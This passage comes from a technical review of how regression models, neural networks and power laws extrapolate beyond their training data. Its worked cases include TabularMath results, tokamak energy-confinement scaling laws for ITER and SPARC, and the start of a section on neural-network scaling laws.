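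This result is compatible with the straight lines of Xu and colleagues because the two concern different kinds of novelty. If a ReLU network has no added constants, doubling every input exactly doubles the output, so its predictions grow along any direction that affects its output. Extrapolating to a much larger reactor resembles this case. A sketch of a dog is closer to an input of ordinary size in an unfamiliar direction, which produces a weak signal.

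The tendency has exceptions. Images deliberately altered to fool a network pushed its predictions further from the constant. Adding speckled noise to images of faces also moved an age-estimating network's predictions away from the constant. The network predicted higher ages, possibly because it treated rough texture as wrinkles.

Designers can use the return to a constant by making the constant a cautious choice. Kang and colleagues trained a network on a task with ten classes, where a correct answer scored 1 point, a wrong one scored −4 and abstaining scored 0. The network predicted the points for each option. The average over the training data was −3.5 for naming any particular class and 0 for abstaining, so the network abstained more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier almost never abstained. The tendency is less helpful for a quantity like confinement time, because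 the average of past machines looks like an ordinary prediction.

### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models, a newer kind of flexible model, are transformers (the type of network behind language models) pretrained on an enormous number of tables, many of them synthetic. To make a prediction, such a model takes the user's training cases and the new case as input, and its weights stay fixed. The extensive pretraining might help it extrapolate.

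*TabularMath* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 114 tasks made from school and competition mathematics problems. In each task, a short program computes an exact answer from several numbers, and the model sees only a table of inputs and answers. For the out-of-distribution test, Cheng and colleagues held out the 20% of rows with the largest answers. With 128 rows per task, 96% of the held-out answers in the school-level tasks were larger than every training answer, but in 82% of the held-out cases, every input was within its training range. The results below are for the 100 school-level tasks.

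| Method | Exact answers, in-distribution | Exact answers, out-of-distribution | Median R², out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 5.2% | 0.0% | −4.06 |
| TabPFN v2.5 (tabular foundation model) | 39.5% | 7.8% | 0.76 |
| Power law | 25.2% | 21.8% | 0.53 |
| Quadratic polynomial | 42.0% | 38.0% | 0.94 |
| GPT-OSS-120B (language model) | 49.6% | 39.2% | −1.25 |
| PySR (automatic search for a formula) | 81.9% | 76.1% | 1.00 |

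TabPFN was the only tabular method in the study to follow the trend beyond the training answers at this sample size, but it rarely predicted the exact value. Going from 128 to 2,048 rows raised its in-distribution score by 22.5 points but its out-of-distribution score by only 0.4. The language model got every held-out answer right in 32 tasks and none right in 49. In those 49, its errors were large enough to make its median R² negative.

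The power law's predictions were correct for every out-of-distribution question in the 11 tasks where the answer is a product of powers, which matches the law's form, but for only 2% of those in the 19 quadratic tasks, where the form is wrong. TabPFN scored 0.3% on the 11 product tasks.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that the tabular models failed because of their built-in assumptions, not a lack of information, since PySR recovered the rule from the same rows in 72 of the 100 tasks. This is convincing for these tasks, but they favour methods that search for formulas, because the answers contain no measurement error and most of the rules are short. On the competition problems, no method got more than about 18% of the out-of-distribution answers right.

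Differences between models can be much smaller on noisier data about people. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues, 2026) compared nine such models on predicting loan repayment, lead in children's blood and voter turnout. The probability that a model ranked a random positive case above a random negative one fell by 0.003 to 0.060 on new groups of people, depending mostly on the dataset, and no model was consistently more robust than the others. Making yes-or-no predictions for new groups is a milder test than predicting values larger than any in the data.

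### Three parts of the error

Splitting the error under shift into parts helps explain why the choice of model matters enormously in some tests and barely in others. Galstyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar split in *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* for algorithms meant to work in new settings. The version here starts from a fixed dataset and a single new case.

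Let T be the true outcome. Several relations may be consistent with the data and with everything else that is known, so treat T as uncertain and write m for its average over those relations. Let f be the model's prediction, which may vary between training runs on the same data, and let f̄ be its average. Then

average squared error = variance of T + (f̄ − m)² + variance of f

A flexible model's error outside its training data has three parts: what could not be learned from the data, the bias from the model's assumed shape, and the spread between fits.

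If the measurements in the four-point example may be wrong by about 2%, the true curve, the fitted power law and the tanh curve all fit them acceptably. At x = 1,000, these curves give 48, 651 and 13 respectively. If all three are equally likely and errors are measured in ln y, the best single prediction is their geometric mean, 74.

| Prediction at x = 1,000 | What the data could not reveal | Bias of the assumed shape | Total |
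|---|---|---|---|
| Tree, 6.9 | 2.65 | 5.62 | 8.27 |
| Piecewise-linear, 799 | 2.65 | 5.67 | 8.32 |
| Power law, 651 | 2.65 | 4.74 | 7.39 |
| Piecewise-linear on logarithms, 524 | 2.65 | 3.84 | 6.49 |
| Best single prediction, 74 | 2.65 | 0 | 2.65 |

The tree and the piecewise-linear model have nearly the same total error, although one predicts 7 and the other 800. Both would be accurate to about 2% on new measurements at the original four values of x, so their shift gaps are nearly the same too. Similar shift gaps therefore don't show that two models share a weakness, because the models can be wrong by similar amounts in opposite directions.

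The spread between fits is zero in the table because none of these fits involves chance. If a network's predictions of ln y varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 1, this variation would add 1 to its total. Averaging ten such networks would reduce the added amount to 0.1 and leave the other two parts unchanged.

Changing the model class can reduce the bias and the spread, but reducing the first part requires new data or new knowledge. Sometimes a small amount is enough. For example, the three candidate relations predict 13, 25 and 39 at x = 50, so a single measurement there would distinguish them.

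The first part also depends on what one assumes. If the form a·x/(1 + x/K) is known to be right, four error-free measurements determine the ceiling exactly. With random errors of 2%, the same form gives a 95% range of very roughly 35 to 80 at x = 1,000, which is wide but far better than any model in the table gives.

In the tasks of Cheng and colleagues, the answers were exact and most rules were simple, so the first part of the error was small and a better choice of model removed most of the error. The models that Loza and colleagues tested had similar gaps, as one would expect if the first part were large. But models with the same bias would also have similar gaps, so the test can't distinguish the two explanations. Simple models can lose much of their disadvantage for the same reasons. In Muckley, Saal and colleagues' *Interpretable models for extrapolation in scientific machine learning*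 (2022), one-input linear models had twice the average error of forests and networks in interpolation, but only 5% more in extrapolation.

### Equal scores, different models

Models with the same in-distribution score can still make very different predictions outside the training data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. Arbitrary choices, such as the random seed that sets the network's starting weights, then determine which model it produces.

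Their simplest example has only two constants to fit. In a standard model of an epidemic, β is the rate at which an infected person infects others and D is how long an infection lasts. While nearly everybody is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. If it is 0.2 per day, infections might last one day with β = 1.2 or 20 days with β = 0.25. The early curves are identical, but about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 48% in the second. An algorithm that fits β and D will return one pair or another depending on where it starts its search. Correlated inputs in a power law cause the same problem, and the example shows that small models can be underspecified too.

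Large networks that perform almost equally well on ordinary test data often differ much more on altered data. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test images, accuracy averaged 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7% with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, over 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images gave little indication of its accuracy on the pixelated ones. The spread was smaller on a separate collection of photographs of objects in unusual settings, where the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

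Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test set. Wang and colleagues repeated their entire training process ten times partly because of such variation.

Training several copies of a model is therefore a useful check, and strong disagreement between them is a good reason not to trust any one of them. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, because all the copies can share the same limitation. For example, no tree fitted to the four points will predict more than 6.9 at x = 1,000.

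### What would make extrapolation possible

Theorists have asked what has to be true for a model to work on new data at all. The best-known answer for classifiers is a bound by the computer scientist Shai Ben-David and colleagues:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + ½d + λ

The term d measures how easily the available models can distinguish the old inputs from the new ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error that any single available model could achieve on the old and new data. It is large if the relation between inputs and outcome has changed.

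The bound is usually of little practical help for real extrapolation. If the new inputs lie entirely outside the old range, even very simple models can separate the two sets, so d is 2. The right-hand side is then at least 1, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. Calculating λ also requires outcomes for the new cases. The bound is best understood as a list of what can go wrong. It covers the worst case, so actual performance may be much better.

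A stronger guarantee is possible if the relation is assumed to be linear. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide ReLU network, given enough data, learns a linear relation correctly everywhere if the training cases surround the origin in every direction. In experiments, errors grew considerably when the training data left out some directions. Power laws are linear in the logarithms, so if a power law is true and the logged data are centred and spread in all directions, a network could in principle recover it and extrapolate as well as the formula. The guarantee fails for the hypothetical database of five tokamaks whose current always equals their radius, because most directions are missing.

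Shen and Meinshausen (2023), in *Engression*, rely on a different assumption, about where the noise enters. Regression normally assumes

Y = g(X) + η

where g is the true relation and η is random noise. Each outcome is then the value of g at an x inside the data plus something random, so it contains no information about g outside. If the noise instead affects the input,

Y = g(X + η)

some of the outcomes measured near the edge of the data are really values of g from beyond it.

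Suppose that the outcome is g(x + noise), where g always increases and the noise has a median of zero and the same distribution at every x. The median outcome at each x is then g(x). Suppose also that the data end at x = 8. If the 90th percentile of the outcomes at x = 6 equals the median outcome at x = 8, the 90th percentile of the noise must be 2. The 90th percentile of the outcomes at x = 8 is therefore g(10), even though there are no data at x = 10. More noise makes it possible to estimate g further beyond the data. An ordinary regression estimates only the average or the median and so loses this information, which is why engression trains a neural network to reproduce the full distribution of outcomes.

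Shen and Meinshausen report that the assumption suits many real datasets, and in the settings they analysed, the method reverts to a straight line when the assumption is wrong. But the size of the noise limits how much further the method can extrapolate. Extending the range from x = 8 to x = 1,000 this way would require input errors of nearly 1,000.

### Does in-distribution accuracy carry over?

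Test results can be more regular than one might expect, given how little theory guarantees. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly on image tasks, and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on shifted data. When the two accuracies were plotted against each other on a scale that stretches out values near 0% and 100%, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line. For 1,060 models trained on a standard set of small photographs and tested on a newly collected version of it, R² was 0.997. For models tested on satellite images from later years and scored by accuracy in the worst-performing region, it was 0.984.

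Older methods such as random forests and nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as neural networks. More training data, longer training or different settings moved a model only along the line. Models were generally still less accurate on the shifted data than on the familiar test. But anyone choosing between two models for these shifts could have used the familiar test to pick the better one.

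Models that were more accurate on familiar data were not always more accurate on new data. In a task of detecting tumours in tissue images, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored between about 50%, which is no better than guessing, and 95% on a new one. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with irrelevant inputs can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher accuracy on familiar data do worse when the data change.

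A more basic objection is that researchers may have been testing on the wrong shifts. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) is about spurious correlations, which help predictions in the training data but don't hold elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model for detecting collapsed lungs in chest images. Many of the patients with the condition already had a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment, and the model learned to look for the tube. Such a model could do very well on held-out images from the same source but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

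A test exposes this problem only if the correlation between tube and disease weakens or reverses in the new data. Salaudeen and colleagues derived conditions under which a shift exposes it, and showed that accuracy on familiar and shifted data should not be strongly and positively correlated under those conditions. Most leading benchmarks show such a correlation, so by this argument they are unsuitable for testing whether a model relies on spurious correlations. The argument also implies that the straight lines partly reflect which datasets researchers happened to collect.

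Averages can also hide failures within a benchmark. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found subsets of standard shifted test sets where models with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy under shift. Some made up more than half of the test set. The researchers used a method designed to find such subsets, so the result doesn't show how often a new application will resemble one.

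The objection seems right about tests for spurious correlations, but the straight lines are still useful. If a new application differs from the training data in the same mild ways as these benchmarks, in-distribution accuracy is probably a decent guide. It is a less reliable guide to predictions far beyond the data, especially when the models being compared assume different shapes. In the tests by Cheng and colleagues, TabPFN beat the power law by 14 percentage points on exact in-distribution answers, but lost to it by 14 points when the answers were larger than those in training. TabPFN was still ahead on the larger answers by median R², so which model did better under shift depended on whether users needed exact values or only the trend.

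## Predicting heat confinement in fusion reactors

Turbulence carries heat out of a tokamak's plasma, and the energy confinement time largely determines how much heating a reactor needs to replace that heat. ITER's designers plan to run it in H-mode, in which an insulating layer forms at the edge of the plasma and, according to *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation*, doubles the confinement. All the laws and networks compared below were fitted to H-mode data.

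### The 1998 law and its successors

The 1998 formula, known as IPB98(y,2), was fitted to 1,310 records. The database has since grown to more than 7,500 standard records. Many of the new ones come from JET in England and ASDEX Upgrade in Germany, after these machines switched from carbon to metal walls. In *The updated ITPA global H-mode confinement database*, Verdoolaege, Kaye and colleagues fitted new power laws to the larger database. The main one is called ITPA20, and a variant, ITPA20-IL, uses only records that resemble ITER's planned operation. *H-Mode Confinement in Tokamaks with Fully Metallic Walls* (Verdoolaege and Hall, 2023) gives the exponents of the 1998 law and of this variant.

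| Input | IPB98(y,2) | ITPA20-IL |
|---|---|---|
| Plasma current | 0.93 | 1.29 ± 0.17 |
| Magnetic field | 0.15 | −0.13 ± 0.17 |
| Density | 0.41 | 0.15 ± 0.10 |
| Lost power | −0.69 | −0.64 ± 0.06 |
| Major radius | 1.97 | 1.19 ± 0.29 |
| Elongation (how tall the plasma's cross-section is for its width) | 0.78 | 0.67 ± 0.65 |
| Minor radius divided by major radius | 0.58 | not used |
| Triangularity (how D-shaped the cross-section is) | not used | 0.56 ± 0.35 |
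| Mass of the fuel ions | 0.19 | 0.30 ± 0.17 |

Some of these exponents are so uncertain that the data don't show whether a stronger magnetic field, with everything else fixed, helps or harms confinement. Within one error bar, quadrupling the field changes ITPA20-IL's prediction by anything from −34% to +6%, while it raises the 1998 law's prediction by 23%. For ITPA20, Butt and colleagues put the uncertainty at up to 100% of the exponent for field and triangularity, and at more than 200% for the ratio of the two radii. The error bars are this wide partly because the inputs are correlated. When Verdoolaege and Hall allowed for this in a sensitivity analysis, the error bars became about ten times larger.

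The two laws' predictions for ITER differ less than their individual exponents suggest. Doubling only the radius multiplies the predicted confinement time by 3.9 under the 1998 law and by 2.3 under ITPA20-IL. If the current doubles too, the factors are 7.5 and 5.6. These are proportionally closer because the newer law's larger exponent for current partly offsets its smaller exponent for size. ITER will have a larger radius and current than existing machines. ITPA20-IL predicts a confinement time of 2.90 ± 0.46 seconds for it, compared with about 3.6 seconds from the 1998 law.

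*Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* gives the 1998 prediction a 95% interval of ±28%, or roughly 2.7 to 4.7 seconds, which includes the newer predictions. The interval is probably too narrow, because its calculation assumes that the law has the correct form. In *Scalings for Tokamak Energy Confinement*, Yushmanov, Takizuka and colleagues (1990) called the interval from an earlier law a lower bound on the real uncertainty for this reason, and because it didn't account for differences between tokamaks that the inputs don't capture.

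### Why the size exponent fell

The exponent of the major radius has fallen as the database has grown. Hall and colleagues fitted the same form of scaling law to three successive versions of the database, excluding spherical tokamaks, and got exponents of 1.7, 1.4 and 1.3. Correlations between the inputs make the exponent less stable, but they were similar in all three versions, so they can't explain the whole decline.

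Hall and colleagues then searched for the small group of newer records that lowered the size exponent the most. They used these records to divide the database in two and fitted each part separately. One part gave an exponent of 1.7 and the other 0.56. The two laws fit their own records about equally well, with typical errors of 14% and 15%, but they predict confinement times of 3.8 and 1.9 seconds for ITER.

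To decide which law applies, Hall and colleagues trained a random forest to distinguish the two kinds of record using four dimensionless variables. It gave ITER an 84% probability of belonging with the records that show strong size dependence. This is encouraging for ITER but fairly weak evidence. The forest had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each kind of record) of only 74% to 77% on existing machines, and it is itself a flexible model applied to a machine that has never run. The search also selected records for their weak size dependence, which guaranteed some contrast between the two laws. Hall and colleagues regard the law with the weak size dependence as descriptive, not predictive.

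Luda, Angioni and colleagues (2025) used a model based on plasma physics in *Effect of the plasma size on pedestal and global confinement*. The model's trend with size was close to the 1998 law's and more optimistic than ITPA20-IL's. This is useful support for the 1998 law's size trend because the model doesn't depend on the same regression.

Missing variables may account for some of the decline. *The effect of separatrix density and PFC material on H-mode confinement* (Kotschenreuther, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examines the ratio of the plasma's edge density to its average density, which none of the usual laws includes. In ASDEX Upgrade experiments with carbon walls, high plasma pressure and similar currents, confinement rose by about 40% relative to ITPA20-IL's prediction as the ratio fell from about 0.4 to 0.1. The trend was much weaker with tungsten walls. Closeness to the density limit,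 above which tokamaks can't run reliably, did not explain the trend.

Differences of this kind can distort an exponent. JET is one of the largest machines in the database, so if its new metal wall worsened confinement, a scaling law that doesn't include wall material could underestimate how much confinement improves with size.

### Testing networks against the law

Wang and colleagues tested whether flexible models predict confinement better than a power law. They used 7,546 records from 18 machines, with 70% of the records from JET and ASDEX Upgrade, and compared four methods:

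- a power law with nine inputs
- PySR, the software that searches for a formula
- an ordinary multilayer network
- a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN

The two networks were the same size. Wang and colleagues repeated the whole process ten times, each time with a new random split of the data, new starting weights, a new formula search and newly chosen settings.

On a random fifth of the records, the power law's R² averaged 0.924 and the KAN's averaged 0.968. The KAN's root-mean-square error was 0.035 seconds, a third lower than the power law's 0.053. For the out-of-distribution tests, Wang and colleagues held out all the records above some threshold, such as a field of 4 tesla or a major radius of 3 metres. They also held out the 10% of records with the most unusual combinations of current, field, power, radius and density. The table gives the average R² over the ten repetitions.

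| Test records | Power law | PySR | Multilayer network | KAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random fifth | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.95 | **0.97** |
| Highest density | **0.95** | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Highest lost power | 0.72 | 0.78 | **0.85** | 0.75 |
| Highest current | 0.62 | **0.64** | 0.60 | −0.75 |
| High field | **0.78** | 0.30 | −0.19 | −7.67 |
| Large radius | 0.35 | 0.27 | **0.73** | 0.36 |
| Unusual combinations | 0.86 | 0.69 | **0.89** | 0.05 |

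The KAN scored best on the in-distribution test but did very poorly on high-field machines. One of its ten high-field runs had an R² below −54, which accounts for much of the low average, but the other nine still averaged about −2.5. The scaling law's score on the high-field test varied by less than 0.01 between runs.

However, stable predictions can be wrong. The law's score for large machines was equally steady from run to run, but it was only 0.35, while the multilayer network scored 0.73. The network beat the law in three of the table's six out-of-distribution tests and lost in the other three, so on this evidence neither is generally better at extrapolation.

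The result for large machines is weaker evidence about ITER than it seems, because the test mainly measures how well each model transfers to one unfamiliar machine. Of the 120 held-out records, 100 came from JT-60U in Japan and 20 from JET. The other 3,081 JET records, with radii up to the threshold of 3 metres, stayed in the training data. JT-60U is also much closer in size to JET than to ITER, which will have a major radius of 6.2 metres. In addition, R² can understate a model's accuracy when most of the test cases come from one machine.

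The other tests have similar problems. Of the 86 high-field records, 82 came from Alcator C-Mod, a compact American tokamak, and none of that machine's records remained in the training data. Wang and colleagues call these tests "compound shifts" because machine, size, field and other conditions change together. They did not hold out each machine in turn, which would have tested transfer between machines more directly.

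The short formulas that PySR finds don't always extrapolate reliably. PySR extrapolated better than any other method in the tests by Cheng and colleagues, where the answers followed exact rules. The fusion data are noisy and may not follow any short rule. On these data, PySR scored about the same as the power law on the random test but was much less stable outside the training data, with a standard deviation of 0.49 between runs for high-field machines.

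None of the models could predict confinement in spherical tokamaks, where the plasma is shaped more like a cored apple than a ring doughnut. Wang and colleagues held out all 277 records in which the minor radius was more than half the major radius, including every record from the three spherical machines in the database. Every model had a negative R² on these records, and the law had the highest, at −0.34. Earlier studies found that confinement depends more on field and less on current in spherical tokamaks than in conventional ones, a difference that no amount of data from conventional machines would reveal.

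### Correcting the law with a network

Wang and colleagues also built a residual model, which keeps the law and adds a learned correction:

ln τ = law + correction

Here τ is the confinement time. The power law was fitted first and frozen, and a network was then trained to predict the remaining error. A correction of 0.2 to ln τ raises the predicted confinement time by 22%, since e^0.2 is 1.22. Training also penalised large corrections, so that the predictions would depart from the power law only when the data justified it.

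The strength of this penalty mattered, and Wang and colleagues chose it without using the test records. Before testing on high-field machines, for example, they temporarily set aside the 10% of training records with the highest fields. They favoured strengths that gave good predictions on both these records and ordinary held-out records, and scored a strength lower still if its predictions for the high-field records were worse than the scaling law's.

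A further version added a gate, which shrinks the correction for cases far from the training data:

ln τ = law + g · correction, with g = exp(−ρs)

The distance s accounts for the spread of each input and the correlations between inputs, and it averages about 1 over the training data. The constant ρ sets how quickly the correction fades with distance. With ρ = 0.5, the gated model keeps 61% of the correction at s = 1 and 14% at s = 4. If the law predicts 0.50 seconds and the correction is 0.2, the ungated model predicts 0.61 seconds, while the gated model predicts 0.51 seconds at s = 4.

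On the random test, the residual models were nearly as accurate as the KAN alone, with an R² of 0.967 using a KAN for the correction and 0.966 using a multilayer network. Their results on the held-out groups were more mixed.

| Test records | Power law | Residual KAN | Residual KAN, gated | Residual multilayer | Residual multilayer, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest density | **0.95** | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
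| Highest lost power | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.80 | **0.84** | **0.84** |
| Highest current | 0.62 | 0.65 | **0.70** | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| High field | **0.78** | 0.44 | 0.76 | −0.67 | −0.17 |
| Large radius | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.60 | **0.65** | 0.57 |
| Unusual combinations | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.92 | **0.94** | **0.94** |
| Spherical tokamaks | **−0.34** | −1.40 | −1.34 | −2.41 | −1.89 |

Starting from the scaling law helped the KAN in every group except the spherical tokamaks, where every method failed. It didn't reliably help the multilayer network, which was more stable than the KAN even without the law. In the high-current, high-field and large-radius groups, the multilayer network did better without the law.

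The gate was most useful for high-field machines, where it raised the residual KAN's average R² from 0.44 to 0.76 and improved nine of the ten runs. The median improvement was only 0.09, so much of the average gain came from large improvements in a few very bad runs. Even with the gate, the model did slightly worse than the scaling law alone. The gate also helped both residual models at high current.

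For large machines, the gate made both models worse because it suppressed useful corrections. None of the ten runs with the multilayer network improved. Wang and colleagues had tuned ρ on training records near the edge of each held-out group. For the residual KAN, this procedure most often gave 0.5 both for high field, where the gate helped, and for large radius, where it did harm, so tuning at the edge of the data evidently did not distinguish the two cases.

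The gate relies on corrections becoming less reliable with distance from the training data, but the results give little support for this. Among high-field records, the residual KAN's correction already made the prediction worse for 74% of records in the nearest fifth, compared with 84% in the farthest fifth. For large machines, the correction reduced the average error at every distance.

Still, the gated residual KAN is arguably the most dependable of these models for conventional tokamaks. Its lowest R² over the six conventional groups was 0.60, compared with 0.35 for the law and −0.19 for the multilayer network alone. Wang and colleagues tuned the model separately for each group, so this advantage depends on knowing the direction of extrapolation in advance, as reactor designers usually do. The spherical tokamaks are a more serious problem because the law itself is wrong for them, and a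 gate that returns predictions to the law can't correct its errors.

### How many inputs does the law need?

Butt and colleagues kept the power law and asked how many inputs it should have. For each number from one to nine, they tried every combination of inputs and kept the one with the highest R² on the full database. Plasma current alone gave 0.777. Adding the major radius raised this to 0.856, and adding the lost power raised it to 0.935. The best three-input law is

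τ = 0.124 · I^1.32 · R^1.07 · P^−0.52

where I is the current in millions of amperes, R is the radius in metres and P is the lost power in megawatts. The remaining six inputs together raised R² only to 0.957.

They then tested whether laws fitted to poorer confinement could predict better confinement. They refitted each law to records with confinement times below a cutoff, trying ten cutoffs between the 30th and 60th percentiles, and measured its error on records between the 85th and 95th percentiles. Laws with one or two inputs did badly. The three-input law was not meaningfully worse than the nine-input law, meaning that any increase in error was within the amount by which the nine-input law's error varied between cutoffs.

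This shows that six of the inputs can be dropped with little loss, but not that dropping them improves prediction. The laws with four and six inputs failed the criterion that the three-input law met. There is no obvious physical reason for a law with four inputs to fail when one with three succeeds, so the test is probably too sensitive to rank laws of similar length.

The better evidence for short laws comes from the test already described, in which laws with three inputs had the lowest error in predicting each new tokamak from its predecessors. Butt and colleagues also ordered the machines by typical confinement time and by a combined score for how closely each resembled a reactor. The best laws had about three to five inputs under these orderings.

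The percentile test and the machine tests share a weakness. Butt and colleagues refitted the constants using only each test's training records, but they kept the inputs they had selected on the full database. The test records had therefore influenced the form of each law. Someone with data from only the earlier machines, or with only the poorer confinement data, might have chosen different inputs.

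This gives the short laws an unfair advantage over the nine-input law. The search picked the three-input law from 84 possible combinations because it worked best on all the data, including the test cases, whereas there is only one way to use all nine inputs. Some of the three-input law's apparent advantage may come from this selection. But selection can't easily explain why the error in predicting new tokamaks rose when laws used more than three inputs, because there are 126 ways to choose four inputs and 126 to choose five, so those laws could benefit from selection even more.

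The conclusion that nine inputs are too many therefore seems fairly safe, but the claim that three or four is best is less certain. A fair test would choose the inputs again at every step, using only the data available at that step.

### What the choice of law means for SPARC

The number of inputs matters for SPARC, a compact tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems (CFS) is building in Massachusetts. SPARC is between ASDEX Upgrade and JET in size, so its radius is well within the range of the data. But its planned current of 8.7 million amperes and maximum field of 12.2 tesla are far from typical of existing machines. JET ran at up to 5.1 million amperes after an upgrade in the 1990s, and only about 1% of the records that Wang and colleagues used have fields above 4 tesla.

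Butt and colleagues used each of several laws to calculate SPARC's confinement time and the current it would need to reach its planned performance. The short laws in the table include an extra factor for metal walls.

| Law | Predicted confinement time | Current needed |
|---|---|---|
| IPB98(y,2) | 0.77 s | 8.7 million A |
| ITPA20 | 0.77 s | 8.7 million A |
| Three inputs | 0.68 s | 9.6 million A |
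| Four inputs | 0.58 s | 11.1 million A |
| ITPA20 form, fitted to metal-walled machines only | 0.52 s | 11.2 million A |

The three-input and four-input laws have R² values of 0.939 and 0.946 on the existing data, so their fit gives almost no basis for choosing between them. Yet their predictions for SPARC differ by 15%.

The current has to rise because a reactor's performance depends on the product of density, temperature and confinement time. In Butt and colleagues' analysis, this product grows roughly with the square of the current, so extra current can make up for poorer confinement. The required currents come from a simplified heat-balance calculation and are approximate.

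If the current is too high for the magnetic field, the plasma becomes unstable. Engineers track this risk with the safety factor, which is 3.4 in SPARC's design. At 9.6 million amperes, SPARC could keep it at about 3.0 with a field of 11.9 tesla, which is within the machine's limit. At 11.1 million amperes and the maximum field, it would fall to about 2.7, which Butt and colleagues describe as approaching dangerous territory. Two laws that fit equally well could therefore lead to different conclusions about whether SPARC can reach its target comfortably.

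The prediction falls from 0.77 to 0.68 seconds mostly because the three-input law corrects for a metal wall, not because it uses fewer inputs. The correction multiplies the prediction by 0.896. Without it, the law would predict 0.76 seconds, almost the same as the 1998 law. The four-input law has a wall factor of 0.918, but would predict only 0.63 seconds even without it. Its additional input is elongation, whose exponent is about 0.6 with an uncertainty of 0.44. Adding elongation barely improved the fit but lowered the prediction considerably.

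The prediction from metal-walled machines alone also calls for some caution, because only three machines contribute to that law, and Butt and colleagues doubt that its weak dependence on size will hold beyond them. The two laws that Hall and colleagues obtained by splitting the database give an even wider range for SPARC, from 0.46 to 0.88 seconds.

### Evidence from new machines

The older study *Random Coefficient H-mode Confinement Scalings* reports that an empirical law from around 1990 successfully predicted confinement in later experiments. But those experiments were much closer to the existing data than ITER will be.

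A 2026 result from ST40, a high-field spherical tokamak in England, shows that a power law can hold over only part of a machine's range. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the operators varied the magnetic field. Up to 0.8 tesla, the confinement time rose roughly as the field to the power 2.3, but at higher fields it hardly rose. Extrapolating the low-field result to twice the field would have predicted nearly five times the confinement time. A comparison that combined ST40 with Globus-M2, a Russian spherical tokamak, found a similar levelling off. These results do not test the laws for ITER and SPARC, which are conventional tokamaks.

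SPARC will provide a more direct test. In August 2026, *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026) described its main goal, producing more fusion energy than the plasma absorbs, as still to be achieved. *Harmonogram fúzního reaktoru*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, gives 2027 as the target. CFS also plans to use the results for its next machine, a power plant called ARC. According to the company's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Builds on Learnings from SPARC* (2026), SPARC's data will reduce the remaining uncertainty about ARC's physics.

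If SPARC runs as planned, its measurements should easily distinguish a confinement time of 0.46 seconds from one of 0.88. It will be much harder to tell whether the three-input law or the 1998 law was right, because their predictions differ by only 12% and conditions at the plasma's edge can change the confinement time by more than that. SPARC is also smaller than JET, so even an accurate prediction for SPARC would do little to test the size exponent, which matters most for ITER.

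## Predicting large neural networks from small ones

Developers of large neural networks extrapolate for much the same reason as reactor designers, because they can rarely afford to build the full-size system more than once. If a model and its training data grow in proportion, the computation needed for training grows with the square of the model's size. On this basis, Lourie and colleagues calculate that training one language model with a billion parameters (adjustable weights) takes as much computation as training 64 models with 134 million parameters, or 65,536 models with 4 million. A laboratory can therefore try many designs on small models, fit a law to the results, and use it to decide how large the final model should be and how much text to train it on.

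Predicting large neural networks from small ones is in some ways easier than predicting confinement in a tokamak. Developers choose the model size and the amount of data for every run, so they can avoid the correlated inputs that cause problems in the fusion database. They can also check a prediction by training the larger model.

### Two formulas for the loss

Developers usually predict the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token, averaged over the text. A loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2, or about 14%.

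In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the law

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

where L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other four symbols are constants to fit. With unlimited data, the second term vanishes and the loss is (N_c/N)^α_N, a power law in model size. With an unlimited model, it is (D_c/D)^α_D, a power law in data. The constants N_c and D_c set the height of these two power laws, and α_N and α_D set their slopes.

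In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the law with a floor that appeared earlier, usually called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the floor, A and α describe the loss from the model's limited size, and B and β describe the loss from limited data.

Either law can tell a developer how to divide a budget. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the total computation is C = 6ND, and for a fixed C a larger model means less text. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the Chinchilla law and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives

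α · A/N^α = β · B/D^β

The best N therefore grows as C^a, with a = β/(α + β). If α and β are equal, a is 0.5, and model size and data should grow at the same rate.

### Why the two studies gave different advice

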